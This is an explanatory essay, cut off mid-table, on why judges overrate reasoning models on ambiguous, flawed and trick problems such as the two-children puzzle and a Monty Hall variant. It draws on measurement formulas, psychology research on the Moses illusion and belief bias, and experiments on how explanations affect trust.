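# Why people overrate reasoning models on ambiguous, flawed and trick problems

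## What the error is and how to measure it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are two early examples. Developers train this behaviour using expert solutions, reinforcement learning, or both, and the extra length usually goes with better results in mathematics and programming, as Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. The text of these steps is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Some products show users the whole trace and others only a summary.

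The judge is whoever decides whether the final answer is right. This may be a lay user, a paid rater, an expert or another model. A model in this role is usually called an automated grader.

Overrating is the success rate a judge perceives minus the true success rate. Judges err in both directions, but counting a failure as a success matters most when there is something wrong with the problem itself. For example, someone asks a question with a necessary number missing, and the model writes a page of tidy algebra and gives a definite figure. The person hasn't noticed the omission either, so they count the answer as a success. Over many such questions, the model looks more capable than it is.

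### Ambiguous, mis-specified and trick problems

A question is ambiguous if it has several distinct interpretations that lead to different answers (Saparina and Lapata, 2025, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*). One of the paper's examples is a request to a film database for horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget. The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and the correct list of films depends on which is meant.

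A mis-specified problem lacks a premise, contradicts itself, contains a copying error or has no solution. Fan and colleagues made some by joining the body of one schoolbook problem to the question of another. One gives several facts about how many salty and sweet cookies Paco ate, then asks how many pencils "she" has. Their simplest case is "What is the value of a?" with nothing else said about a. DeepSeek-R1 spent thousands of tokens on it and answered 2. Under their formal test, a problem is missing a premise if the full set of premises logically entails exactly one answer, but the set without that premise does not.

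Unlike ambiguous and mis-specified problems, which are faulty, a trick problem is well-posed and has one right answer, but it resembles a familiar problem with a different answer. In the familiar Monty Hall game, a contestant picks one of three doors, which hide one car and two goats. The host then always opens another door with a goat behind it and offers a switch, and switching wins two times in three. Skeptic's *Dice, Mr. Smith, and Monty* changes one detail: the host opens one of the other doors at random, and it happens to show a goat. A third of all players pick the car and see a goat, a third pick a goat and see the other goat, and a third pick a goat and see the car, which ends their game. A player who sees a goat is equally likely to be in either of the first two groups, so switching makes no difference, and a model that gives the familiar answer of "two in three" is wrong.

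### The two-children puzzle

In 1959, Martin Gardner posed a famous ambiguous problem in his mathematical games column in *Scientific American*. Mr. Smith has two children, and at least one is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? Gardner answered 1/3, but later corrected himself because the answer depends on how we learned that at least one child is a boy. Khovanova (2011) wrote *Martin Gardner's Mistake* to publicise the correction, which is much less well known than the original solution.

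If boys and girls are equally likely and one child's sex doesn't affect the other's, the four kinds of two-child family (BB, BG, GB and GG, with the elder child listed first) each have probability 1/4.

If someone picks Mr. Smith's family at random from a list of all two-child families with at least one boy, the probability that both children are boys is 1/3. The list includes BB, BG and GB families, which are equally common, but no GG families.

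Suppose instead that someone picks a father of two at random, and he truthfully says either "at least one is a boy" or "at least one is a girl", tossing a coin to choose if both are true. A BB father always says "boy", which contributes 1/4 to the probability of hearing it. BG and GB fathers say it half the time and contribute 1/8 each, and a GG father never says it. The total is 1/2. BB fathers contribute half of that total, so the probability that a father who says "boy" has two boys is 1/2.

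A single formula covers both cases. Let q be the chance that a father of two boys ends up as the subject of the sentence "at least one is a boy", and r the same chance for a father of one boy and one girl. Then

probability of two boys = q / (q + 2r).

The list has q = r = 1, which gives 1/3. The coin toss has q = 1 and r = 1/2, which gives 1/2. Khovanova adds two more fathers. One brags and would always say "I have two boys" if he could, so q = 0 and the answer is 0. The other plays down his sons and mentions a daughter whenever he has one, so r = 0 and the answer is 1. The puzzle doesn't specify q or r, so any answer from 0 to 1 is possible. In *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982) made the general point that a model of a word problem has to represent the procedure that produced the information as well as the information itself. One could equally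 call the procedure a missing premise, so whether a problem is ambiguous or mis-specified depends partly on how it is described.

Many people know the two-child problem as a trap. Börgers and Nour Eddine (2023), in *Variations on the two-child problem*, describe how whoever asks it hopes to hear 1/2, so as to announce in triumph that the answer is 1/3. A judge who knows the puzzle this way will find nothing to object to in a model's answer that lists BB, BG and GB and counts one in three, because every line is true of the list procedure. A judge who thinks of the second child as a fresh coin toss will accept a fluent derivation of 1/2 just as easily. Checking the steps doesn't help either judge much, because the model's answer leaves out the assumption that decides between 1/3 and 1/2. Gelman (2010) complained in *Hype about conditional probability puzzles* that the usual explanations avoid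 making the necessary assumptions clear.

Published solutions can contain this error and still read well. Scientific American's *Math Puzzle*, a reprint of Gardner's problem, still gives 1/3 as the only answer. It then describes someone who flips two coins and reports that at least one is heads, having picked that coin at random. It recommends betting that the other is tails and says the reader should expect to win two times in three. But if the person picks one of the two coins at random and reports its face, the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the bet is even.

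An answer key with one reading can also mark defensible answers wrong. Fox and Levav (2004), in *Partition–Edit–Count*, gave the puzzle to 122 business students who had recently studied conditional probability. When Mr. Smith said that at least one of his children was a boy and the question was about "the other child", 85% answered 1/2. When he said that his children were not both girls and the question was whether both were boys, 39% did. Fox and Levav counted only 1/3 as correct under either wording, although a father volunteering a remark about his children is closer to the coin-toss case than to the list case. The students deserve limited credit for answering 1/2, since in their written explanations they mostly counted possibilities and did not consider why Mr. Smith had spoken.

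An answer key for models can have the same weakness. The blog post *Practicing Bayesian Epistemology with “Two Boys” Probability Puzzles* discusses a variant in which a parent has at least one boy "born on a day that I'll tell you in 5 minutes". The post gives 1/3 as the answer and reports that o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong through bad reasoning, but it doesn't record their answers. A commenter pointed out that the answer is 13/27 if the parent has already written down one particular day. A model that reached 13/27 by reasoning from that reading would still be marked wrong under the post's answer key.

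The blog post defends 1/3 by saying that solvers of a mathematics puzzle are supposed to count the cases consistent with the statement and ignore why anyone made it. That's a fair account of the convention for puzzles, but what seems natural to one reader may not to another, as Skeptic points out, and outside puzzle books there is often no convention to follow. In *Discussion: How to solve probability teasers*, Bar-Hillel (1989) answered a critic who wanted only problems with a guaranteed unique solution by arguing that real-life problems seldom come in that form. The convention can justify 1/3 as an answer, but a user who doesn't know that the model relied on it can't tell whether 1/3 answers the question they had. Experts run into this too, for instance with AI solutions that settled the wrong reading of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős.

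### What counts as success on a faulty problem

A model succeeds on a well-posed problem, including a well-posed trick problem, by giving the right answer. A faulty problem has no single right answer, so a model succeeds by naming the fault, asking for what is missing, or stating an interpretation and answering under it. On the two-children puzzle, "1/3, if Mr. Smith comes from a list of families with at least one boy" counts as a success, but "1/3" alone does not.

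Researchers mostly agree on how a model should respond to flawed or ambiguous questions. Fan and colleagues want it to ask for the missing premise or indicate that it cannot proceed. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, treat abstention, meaning a refusal to answer definitively, as the right response to questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Saparina and Lapata prefer a reply that lists up to about five readings, each with its own answer, because a clarifying question adds another round of conversation and one long answer covering every reading can hide the differences between them.

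A clarifying question counts only if it asks for the specific information that is missing. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents on ambiguous instructions, counts "Can you provide more details?" as a failure because it doesn't identify which details. *MIRA-Math* (2026) checks this in mathematics by giving the missing facts to a second model, which releases a fact only when it judges that the solver's request matches it.

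People disagree about whether to count a stated assumption as an error. *ClarEval* also classes "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure, because the agent has invented a constraint instead of asking for clarification. That seems right for an agent about to act on the assumption. For an answer that a person will read, it is better to distinguish between choosing an interpretation and inventing information. The user can object if the model says which of several reasonable readings it chose. But a model that supplies a number the problem never contained has solved a different problem, unless it presents the result as conditional on that number.

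The failure to watch for is choosing one interpretation without saying so, which *ClarEval* names as the most common failure when the agent has a single turn. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found the same failure in ten older chat models, none of them reasoning models. The models typically answered ambiguous factual questions more than 95% of the time, and even the Claude models, which asked most often, included a clarifying question in at most about 5% of replies.

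### Perceived success and true success

Let a be the true accuracy, the share of answers that really are successes. Let f be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the false rejection rate, the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts (1 − m) of the right answers and f of the wrong ones, so

perceived success = (1 − m)a + f(1 − a).

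Subtracting a leaves

overrating = f(1 − a) − ma.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation, written in terms of sensitivity (1 − m) and specificity (1 − f). The paper is about automated graders, but the same algebra applies to human judges.

False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, also matters to anyone who acts on the answers. It equals f(1 − a) divided by perceived success.

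The figures below are invented. They describe a judge who accepts most answers (f = 0.6, m = 0.1) and assesses 100 answers from each of three sets of problems.

| True success | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Perceived success | Overrating | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.5 | 3 | 88.5% | −6.5 points | 3% |
| 80% | 72 | 12 | 84% | +4 points | 14% |
| 20% | 18 | 48 | 66% | +46 points | 73% |

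When the model's true success rate is 80%, the judge's estimate is nearly right. When the true rate is 20%, the judge still perceives a success rate of 66%, and almost three in four accepted answers are wrong, even though the judge is no more likely to accept a wrong answer than before. Accepting wrong answers has little effect on the estimate for ordinary problems, where the model is mostly right, but a large effect for faulty problems if the model mostly fails there.

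When a is 95%, the judge underrates the model instead of overrating it. This happens whenever ma exceeds f(1 − a), which is when a is above f/(f + m). The crossover is at about 86% for this judge, and at 75% for an automated grader with f = 0.3 and m = 0.1, the case Lee and colleagues plot. Judging errors therefore pull scores towards the crossover, raising those below it and lowering those above it.

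The table holds f and m fixed, which can make the judge look more accurate than it is. In an invented set of ten replies to the two-children puzzle, seven answer 1/3 and two answer 1/2, all without conditions, and one explains that the procedure is missing. True success is 10%. A judge whose answer key gives 1/3 accepts seven of the nine failures and rejects the one success, so f is about 0.78 and m is 1. Perceived success is 70%, so overrating is 60 points. Tests can also mark good replies wrong, for instance when they include unsolvable puzzles and count models as failing if they don't solve them.

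### Discrimination and readiness to accept

A judge can have a low false acceptance rate simply by rejecting nearly everything. Discrimination is how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and a standard summary of it is Youden's J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the notation above,

J = (1 − m) − f.

J is the rate at which the judge accepts right answers minus the rate at which the judge accepts wrong ones. A perfect judge has J = 1, and a judge who accepts everything or tosses a coin has J = 0. The judge in the table has J = 0.3. Perceived success equals f + Ja, where f is the rate of accepting wrong answers and a is the true success rate. For that judge, when true success falls 60 points, from 80% to 20%, perceived success falls only 18 points.

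A warning could make this judge stricter without making them any better at finding errors. They might then accept 50% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, which leaves J at 0.3. When true success is 20%, perceived success drops from 66% to 26%, which removes nearly all the overrating, but false trust falls only from 73% to 62%. When true success is 80%, the same judge perceives 44% and underrates the model badly. A remedy for overrating can therefore appear to work very well on a set of faulty problems when it has only made the judge more suspicious, so any trial of one needs to include right answers as well as wrong ones.

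Su and Cardie's study contains a real case, in which a model judged questions instead of answers. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, GPT-4 was right on about 90% of the unambiguous ones but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones. It called most questions of both kinds unambiguous, so the 90% alone doesn't show that it could tell them apart. Youden's J, the sum of the two accuracy rates minus 1, is between about 0.05 and 0.17.

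If f and m are known, one can run the formula backwards and recover the truth:

a = (perceived success − f) / (1 − m − f).

For the judge who perceives 66%, the correction gives (0.66 − 0.6)/0.3 = 0.2, which is the correct value. The denominator is J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. With J = 0.3, a 3-point error in perceived success becomes a 10-point error in the estimate. In the worst case, no correction is possible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated grader that monitored transaction agents and detected only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. It reported no faults at all in one batch, but a reported rate of zero from such a grader puts no limit on the true rate without independent human checks.

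Estimating f and m requires a sample of answers whose correctness someone has established by other means. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 such answers, no matter how many more the grader scores. A false acceptance rate measured on wrong answers to well-posed problems may not hold for problems with a missing premise, where the judge has to notice that something is missing. Most experiments on human judges have used well-posed problems, so f is largely unmeasured for faulty ones.

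## Psychological explanations of why a fluent answer passes

Psychologists studied errors like this one decades before reasoning models existed. Their participants answered trivia questions, rated short statements or checked three-line arguments, so none of the figures below is a false acceptance rate for model output. But the figures do give good reason to expect a high rate when a problem is faulty. The five main explanations call for different remedies. For example, paying judges more won't help much if they can't see what the question lacks.

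### Easy reading and repetition

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some statements were in clearly visible red or blue, and others were in less visible green, yellow or light blue. The students judged the clearly visible statements true more often. The colour of a statement has no bearing on its truth, so they had apparently taken ease of reading as a sign of truth. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, explain how this could happen. People know that familiar material is easier to read, so easy material feels familiar, and a familiar claim seems like one that many others believe.

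The original colour effect was small, and Aktepe and Heck (2025) failed to find it in two online studies, reported in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*. Their participants read high-contrast statements faster but did not rate them as truer.

The evidence for repetition is much stronger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Paraphrases worked at least as well as exact repeats, though few studies tested them. Repetition may work by making a statement easier to process or by strengthening the links between its concepts in memory, so these results support the fluency explanation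 only indirectly.

Repetition raised belief in true and false statements by similar amounts, which suggests that it makes people more willing to accept statements but no better at telling true ones from false ones. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) is consistent with this. It models each judgment as a gradual build-up of evidence towards "true" or "false", and finds that repetition both speeds up reading and biases people towards "true".

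This predicts that repetition will influence a judge of model output more than neat presentation, which will have little effect. If a reasoning trace repeats an unsupported assumption several times, a judge who reads the whole trace may find the assumption more believable than a judge who sees it only once.

### Missing the fault in the question

A judge can also fail to notice that the question itself is wrong. Most people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson discovered this Moses illusion in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts that Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be distorted and unanswerable. Participants who had the relevant knowledge still answered as if the distorted questions were sound 52.3% of the time.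 The illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

The best-supported explanation is partial matching. People compare a question with what they remember and answer it if the fit is good enough. Moses fits well because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. Trick problems should therefore get past a judge most easily when they differ from the familiar version by one small detail. One example is the Monty Hall variant in which the host opens a door at random but the rest of the game is unchanged. A bare "What is the value of a?" is more like the Nixon question, and most judges would probably notice that something was missing.

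The illusion replicates well. Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people and let them mark any question as unanswerable. In the first two experiments, participants still answered 49% and 53% of the distorted questions as if they were undistorted. Ignorance doesn't explain this, since excluding questions for which a participant couldn't supply the correct name afterwards only reduced the rate from 54% to 52%.

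Lack of time doesn't explain it either. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had 100 people answer within five seconds while remembering a visual pattern, then reconsider for as long as they liked. Participants recognised 20.4% of the distorted questions as unanswerable at first and 35.9% after reconsidering. On the sound versions, they were right about 90% of the time at both stages. They had some sense that something was off, since their average confidence in quick answers was 72% when they had missed a distortion and 90% when they had correctly answered a sound question. A judge's stated confidence may therefore be informative even when the verdict is wrong, but people showed the least doubt on the questions that fooled them most often.

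These participants were answering questions, whereas a judge assesses someone else's answer. Erickson and Mattson's second experiment comes closer to judging, because participants decided whether statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" were true. They wrongly accepted 26.5% of these statements. Emphasis also affects whether people notice the error. In a French experiment by Brédart and Modolo, tabulated in Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002), people missed the wrong name 9% of the time when the sentence stressed it ("It was Moses who...") and 34% of the time when the sentence stressed something else. An answer that goes straight to the calculation may similarly draw attention away from a bad premise.

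Some of the experiments in Büttner's table need no outside knowledge, so they are more like a mathematics problem that contradicts itself. Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of an air crash. In one experiment, 76% noticed that survivors should not be buried, but only 49% did when the passage also contained information relevant to choosing a burial place. A flawed word problem full of usable numbers could have the same effect, because it gives the reader something to work on.

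Song and Schwarz tested whether fluency contributes to the illusion by printing the Moses question in either a clear font or a grey script. In the clear font, 15 of 17 students answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 in the script. Correct answers to a sound question, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, fell by the same amount, from 15 of 17 to 8 of 15. But the script didn't just make students more hesitant about everything, because the share who called the Moses question unanswerable rose from 6% to 40%, while nobody said this of the sound question. In a second experiment, with 60 students and a question that named Joshua instead of Jonah, the script cut the error rate from 47% to 23%. These samples are very small, and the colour result failed to replicate, so I wouldn't rely much on these findings.

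### Believable conclusions

Sometimes a judge barely looks at the reasoning because the conclusion seems right. Psychologists call this belief bias and usually study it with syllogisms, such as this one adapted from Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015): no cigarettes are cheap, and some addictive things are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The argument is valid, because the cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes. If the premises are instead "no addictive things are cheap" and "some cigarettes are cheap", the same conclusion is still true in real life but no longer follows, because the new premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

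Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people to judge syllogisms in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. According to Futility Closet, participants accepted 92% of believable conclusions whether or not the argument was valid. They accepted unbelievable conclusions 46% of the time when the argument was valid and 8% when it was invalid. Youden's J, which here is the acceptance rate for valid arguments minus the rate for invalid ones, is therefore 0 for believable conclusions and 0.38 for unbelievable ones. Participants could detect bad logic to some extent, but they didn't do so when the conclusion was believable.

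*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* describes two main explanations of belief bias. One is selective scrutiny, in which people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The other is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. Evidence on reading order gives some support to selective scrutiny. *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task* notes that when participants in a 1983 study thought aloud, those who started from the conclusion relied more on belief, and those who started from the premises reasoned better.

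If judges scrutinize answers selectively, they will accept a plausible number and investigate an absurd one. A judge will probably reread the problem if a model concludes that Paco has minus three pencils, but may not if it concludes that he has seven. Belief bias also makes judges reject right answers. In the random-host version of Monty Hall, a judge who remembers "two in three" from the standard version is likely to accept that wrong answer, and may mark down a model that correctly says switching makes no difference.

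### The presumption that a question has an answer

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people expect one another to cooperate in conversation. A listener assumes that a question has an answer and that a speaker has adequate evidence for what they assert. Both assumptions make people more likely to accept a confident reply to a faulty problem. Experiments have since found that people detect fewer errors when the tone is confident.

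The evidence is against one version of this explanation, in which people notice that Moses is the wrong name but politely answer the question the speaker must have meant. Reder and Kusbit told some participants to answer literally and others to overlook small slips. If people first noticed a slip and then overlooked it, the second task should have been harder because it involved an extra step. Speckmann and Unkelbach report that participants were faster and more accurate at it. Speckmann and Unkelbach also gave their own participants an option for unanswerable questions, which made it perfectly cooperative to point out a fault, and the illusion persisted.

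A weaker version of the explanation is still possible, in which people don't look closely because they presume cooperation. Seeing an option on a screen wouldn't necessarily make them suspicious. But in another experiment that Speckmann and Unkelbach describe, a fishy smell, which English speakers associate with suspicion, did reduce the illusion.

If a user makes an obvious typo and the model silently answers the intended question, the judge may be right to accept the answer. Silent correction becomes a problem when several corrections are plausible, or when the model invents the missing fact.

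### The cost of checking

Checking an answer takes time and effort, so people often don't do it. Suppose a judge thinks there is a probability p that an answer is wrong. Let d be the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c.

With invented figures of 5% for p, 50% for d and $100 for L, the check is worth $2.50, so spending ten minutes on it isn't worthwhile for anyone who values their time at more than $15 an hour. If the problem is faulty and the model fails on 80% of such problems, the same check is worth $40, but the judge doesn't know the problem is faulty and so still assumes 5%. Rereading the steps is also unlikely to reveal a missing premise, which lowers d and makes the usual kind of check even less worthwhile.

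Paying people to be right helped only a little, which suggests that lack of effort is not the main obstacle. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in their last two experiments, with 613 students. In the best-paid groups, students gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12 on top of a flat fee. They gave the "two" type of answer to 7.8 of the 20 distorted questions, compared with 8.9 for students without incentives. But they were not significantly better at recognising these questions as unanswerable, and mostly chose "don't know" more often, which cost them nothing.

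This counts against the idea that people fall for the Moses illusion mainly because they don't make the effort to think. It is weaker evidence about how people judge reasoning models. Rereading a one-line trivia question takes seconds, while checking a page of algebra may take half an hour and require skills the judge doesn't have. The effort of checking could easily matter more when people judge a model's answer.

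### Why trusting a fluent answer is often reasonable

There's a good case for using fluency and confidence as cues, because nobody can check everything they read. If clear, assured answers are usually right, a judge who trusts them will do better than one who ignores how an answer sounds.

Bayes' rule shows when this works. Let a be the share of answers that are right, s the share of right answers that are fluent and t the share of wrong answers that are fluent. The probability that a fluent answer is right is

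as / (as + (1 − a)t).

Again with invented figures, suppose a human expert has a = 0.8, s = 0.9 and t = 0.3. A fluent answer from this expert is right about 92% of the time. If a model has the same a and s but is just as fluent when it is wrong, t is also 0.9. Its fluency then carries no information about whether an answer is right, and the probability is only 80%. On a set of faulty problems where the model succeeds 20% of the time, the probability is 20%. A judge who learned the 92% figure from people and applies it to the model will be badly wrong on those problems, even though trusting fluency was sensible with people.

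Experiments support the idea that people learn this habit. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, argues that repeated statements seem true because fluency and truth usually go together. When a training phase paired fluency with falsehood, participants began to judge fluent statements as less true. The new association carried over from statements made fluent by colour contrast to statements made fluent by repetition. So judges should be able to stop trusting fluency where it misleads them. But they need feedback to learn this, and someone who never discovers that a problem was faulty gets none. They will keep learning the opposite from ordinary problems, where the model is mostly right.

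People don't believe everything they read. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as considerably more accurate than false news. They were also better at recognising false items as false than true items as true, so if anything they were too sceptical. But a false headline often clashes with what the reader already knows, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem can look just like a right one.

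### Predictions that separate the explanations

One way to tell these mechanisms apart is to warn judges that some problems may be faulty. How much this should help, and what would help more, depends on which mechanism is at work.

| Explanation | Expected effect of a general warning | What should help more |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency and repetition | Small, unless judges realise why the text feels right | Less repetitive text |
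| Partial matching | Small, because a close match still passes | Pointing to the suspect premise |
| Belief bias | Small when the answer is plausible | Hiding the answer until judges have checked the steps |
| Noticing the fault but politely ignoring it | Large | Nothing further |
| Cost of checking | Moderate, because judges expect more errors | Quicker checks or higher stakes |

Existing evidence suggests that warnings aren't enough. The Moses experiments routinely include one, and people still miss many of the distortions. This rules out politeness as the only reason people don't point out distortions, though it doesn't show how many more errors they would make without a warning. Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition was 0.34 standard deviations when people were warned before first seeing the statements and 0.44 when they weren't, which was not a reliable difference. Asking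 people to judge each statement's truth when they first saw it worked much better, with an effect of only 0.10.

Newstead and colleagues had reported that instructions stressing logical necessity could counteract belief bias, but the bias persisted in the first experiment in *Debiasing by instruction*.

Pointing to the suspect word looks more promising. In an experiment by Kamas, Reder and Ayers that Büttner lists, people responded correctly to 66% of questions when the critical word was in capitals and 53% when it wasn't. Part of the gain came from people being more willing to call any question faulty, but they also got better at telling distorted questions from sound ones. Partial matching predicts this improvement, because the capitals make people compare the word they would otherwise pass over. This is less helpful to someone judging a model, because whoever adds the capitals must already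 know where the fault is.

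## Experiments on whether explanations make people accept wrong answers

An explanation of a wrong answer might expose the mistake or make the answer more convincing. To find out which, researchers have shown people model output with and without explanations and asked whether the answers are right. Nearly all the problems were well-posed. The experiments show fairly consistently that explanations make people accept more answers, but the evidence that people accept more *wrong* answers is weaker than some of the papers' summaries suggest.

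### How far people overestimate a model

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen option. For short answers, it is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true or false.

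In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Two groups saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. A third group saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. None of the three models is a reasoning model. The researchers chose many questions on which the model's confidence was low, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time.

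Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. They sorted the confidence estimates into bands, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. For GPT-3.5, the average error was 10 points for the model's own confidence and 26 points for people's. For PaLM 2, it was 15 and 29 points. This calibration gap between model and people came mostly from people being too confident. The gap was much smaller on the trivia questions, where the average error was 14.1 points for GPT-4o and 16.5 for people, so how much people overestimate a model depends on the model, the questions or both.

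The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the models' own confidence and people's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The score is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The models' confidence scored 0.75–0.78, but people's scored only 0.59–0.60, even when they could read the explanation.

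People had little knowledge of their own to rely on. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also picked an answer themselves, and they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better than others at judging the model's answers on it.

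### Whether longer explanations are more convincing

If repetition makes claims more believable, long explanations should convince people more than short ones. In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64–115 words and short ones 24–34, while replies without an explanation gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long explanations. But long explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The long explanations contained more arguments as well as more repetition, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two convinced people.

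Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, found that people agreed with a model slightly more often when they saw some of its reasoning, but that showing them more of it had no detectable further effect. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and predict whether a company had hired each candidate, with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a brief argument for it, and a third saw that argument plus two more for the same recommendation. In the first half of the experiment, people's final decisions agreed with the model 88.7% of the time without reasoning, 90.0% with one argument and 90.7% with three. In the second half, the figures were 77.3%, 81.3% and 81.7%. Both versions of the reasoning were tidied up from the model's original output, so a raw trace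 of several thousand words could still have a different effect.

Visible "thinking" can change people's impressions of a chatbot even when it contains no reasoning. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal problems with a chatbot. Before giving its advice, one version displayed a short statement that it aimed to provide expert, evidence-based guidance. People described this version as trustworthy and competent, while a version with no visible thinking seemed to them to make little effort. The researchers used the same prompts to generate the advice in both versions. The problems had no right or wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether people would have accepted more errors.

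### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured agreement with right and wrong answers separately. In their main experiment, 308 people each answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

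| Theta's reply | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This result comes from how the researchers chose the questions, so the 78% isn't a typical false acceptance rate. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, agreement rose 11 points for right answers and about 5 for wrong ones. With sources, it rose 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found no reliable sign that explanations affected agreement with one more than the other.

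Without sources, people rated the justification for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. An explanation also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%. That could be especially harmful when the problem is faulty, since a follow-up question is one of the main ways a user might discover that something is missing.

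In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that neither adding an explanation nor making it more persuasive reliably changed people's accuracy, though they had expected persuasive explanations to lower it. Their 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and in an unplanned analysis, much of the extra agreement with explained predictions was on cases where the model was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations worked no better than neutral ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

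Explanations can also help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They were most accurate, and recovered best from errors, when they had explanations from a language model rather than explanations by experts or information about probabilities. This may be because a logic problem contains everything needed to check the argument, whereas people can't check a prediction about a stranger's income just by reading the explanation.

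### Reasoning traces on exam problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested full reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, who were meant to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged the model's answers, four right and four wrong, to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random for each person. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

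Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the problem and the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the full trace, a summary of it, an explanation of why the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the explanations and arguments after R1 had answered, without reference to R1's reasoning.

In the table below, discrimination is Youden's J, and false trust is again the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

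| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | False trust | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% | 53.8% |
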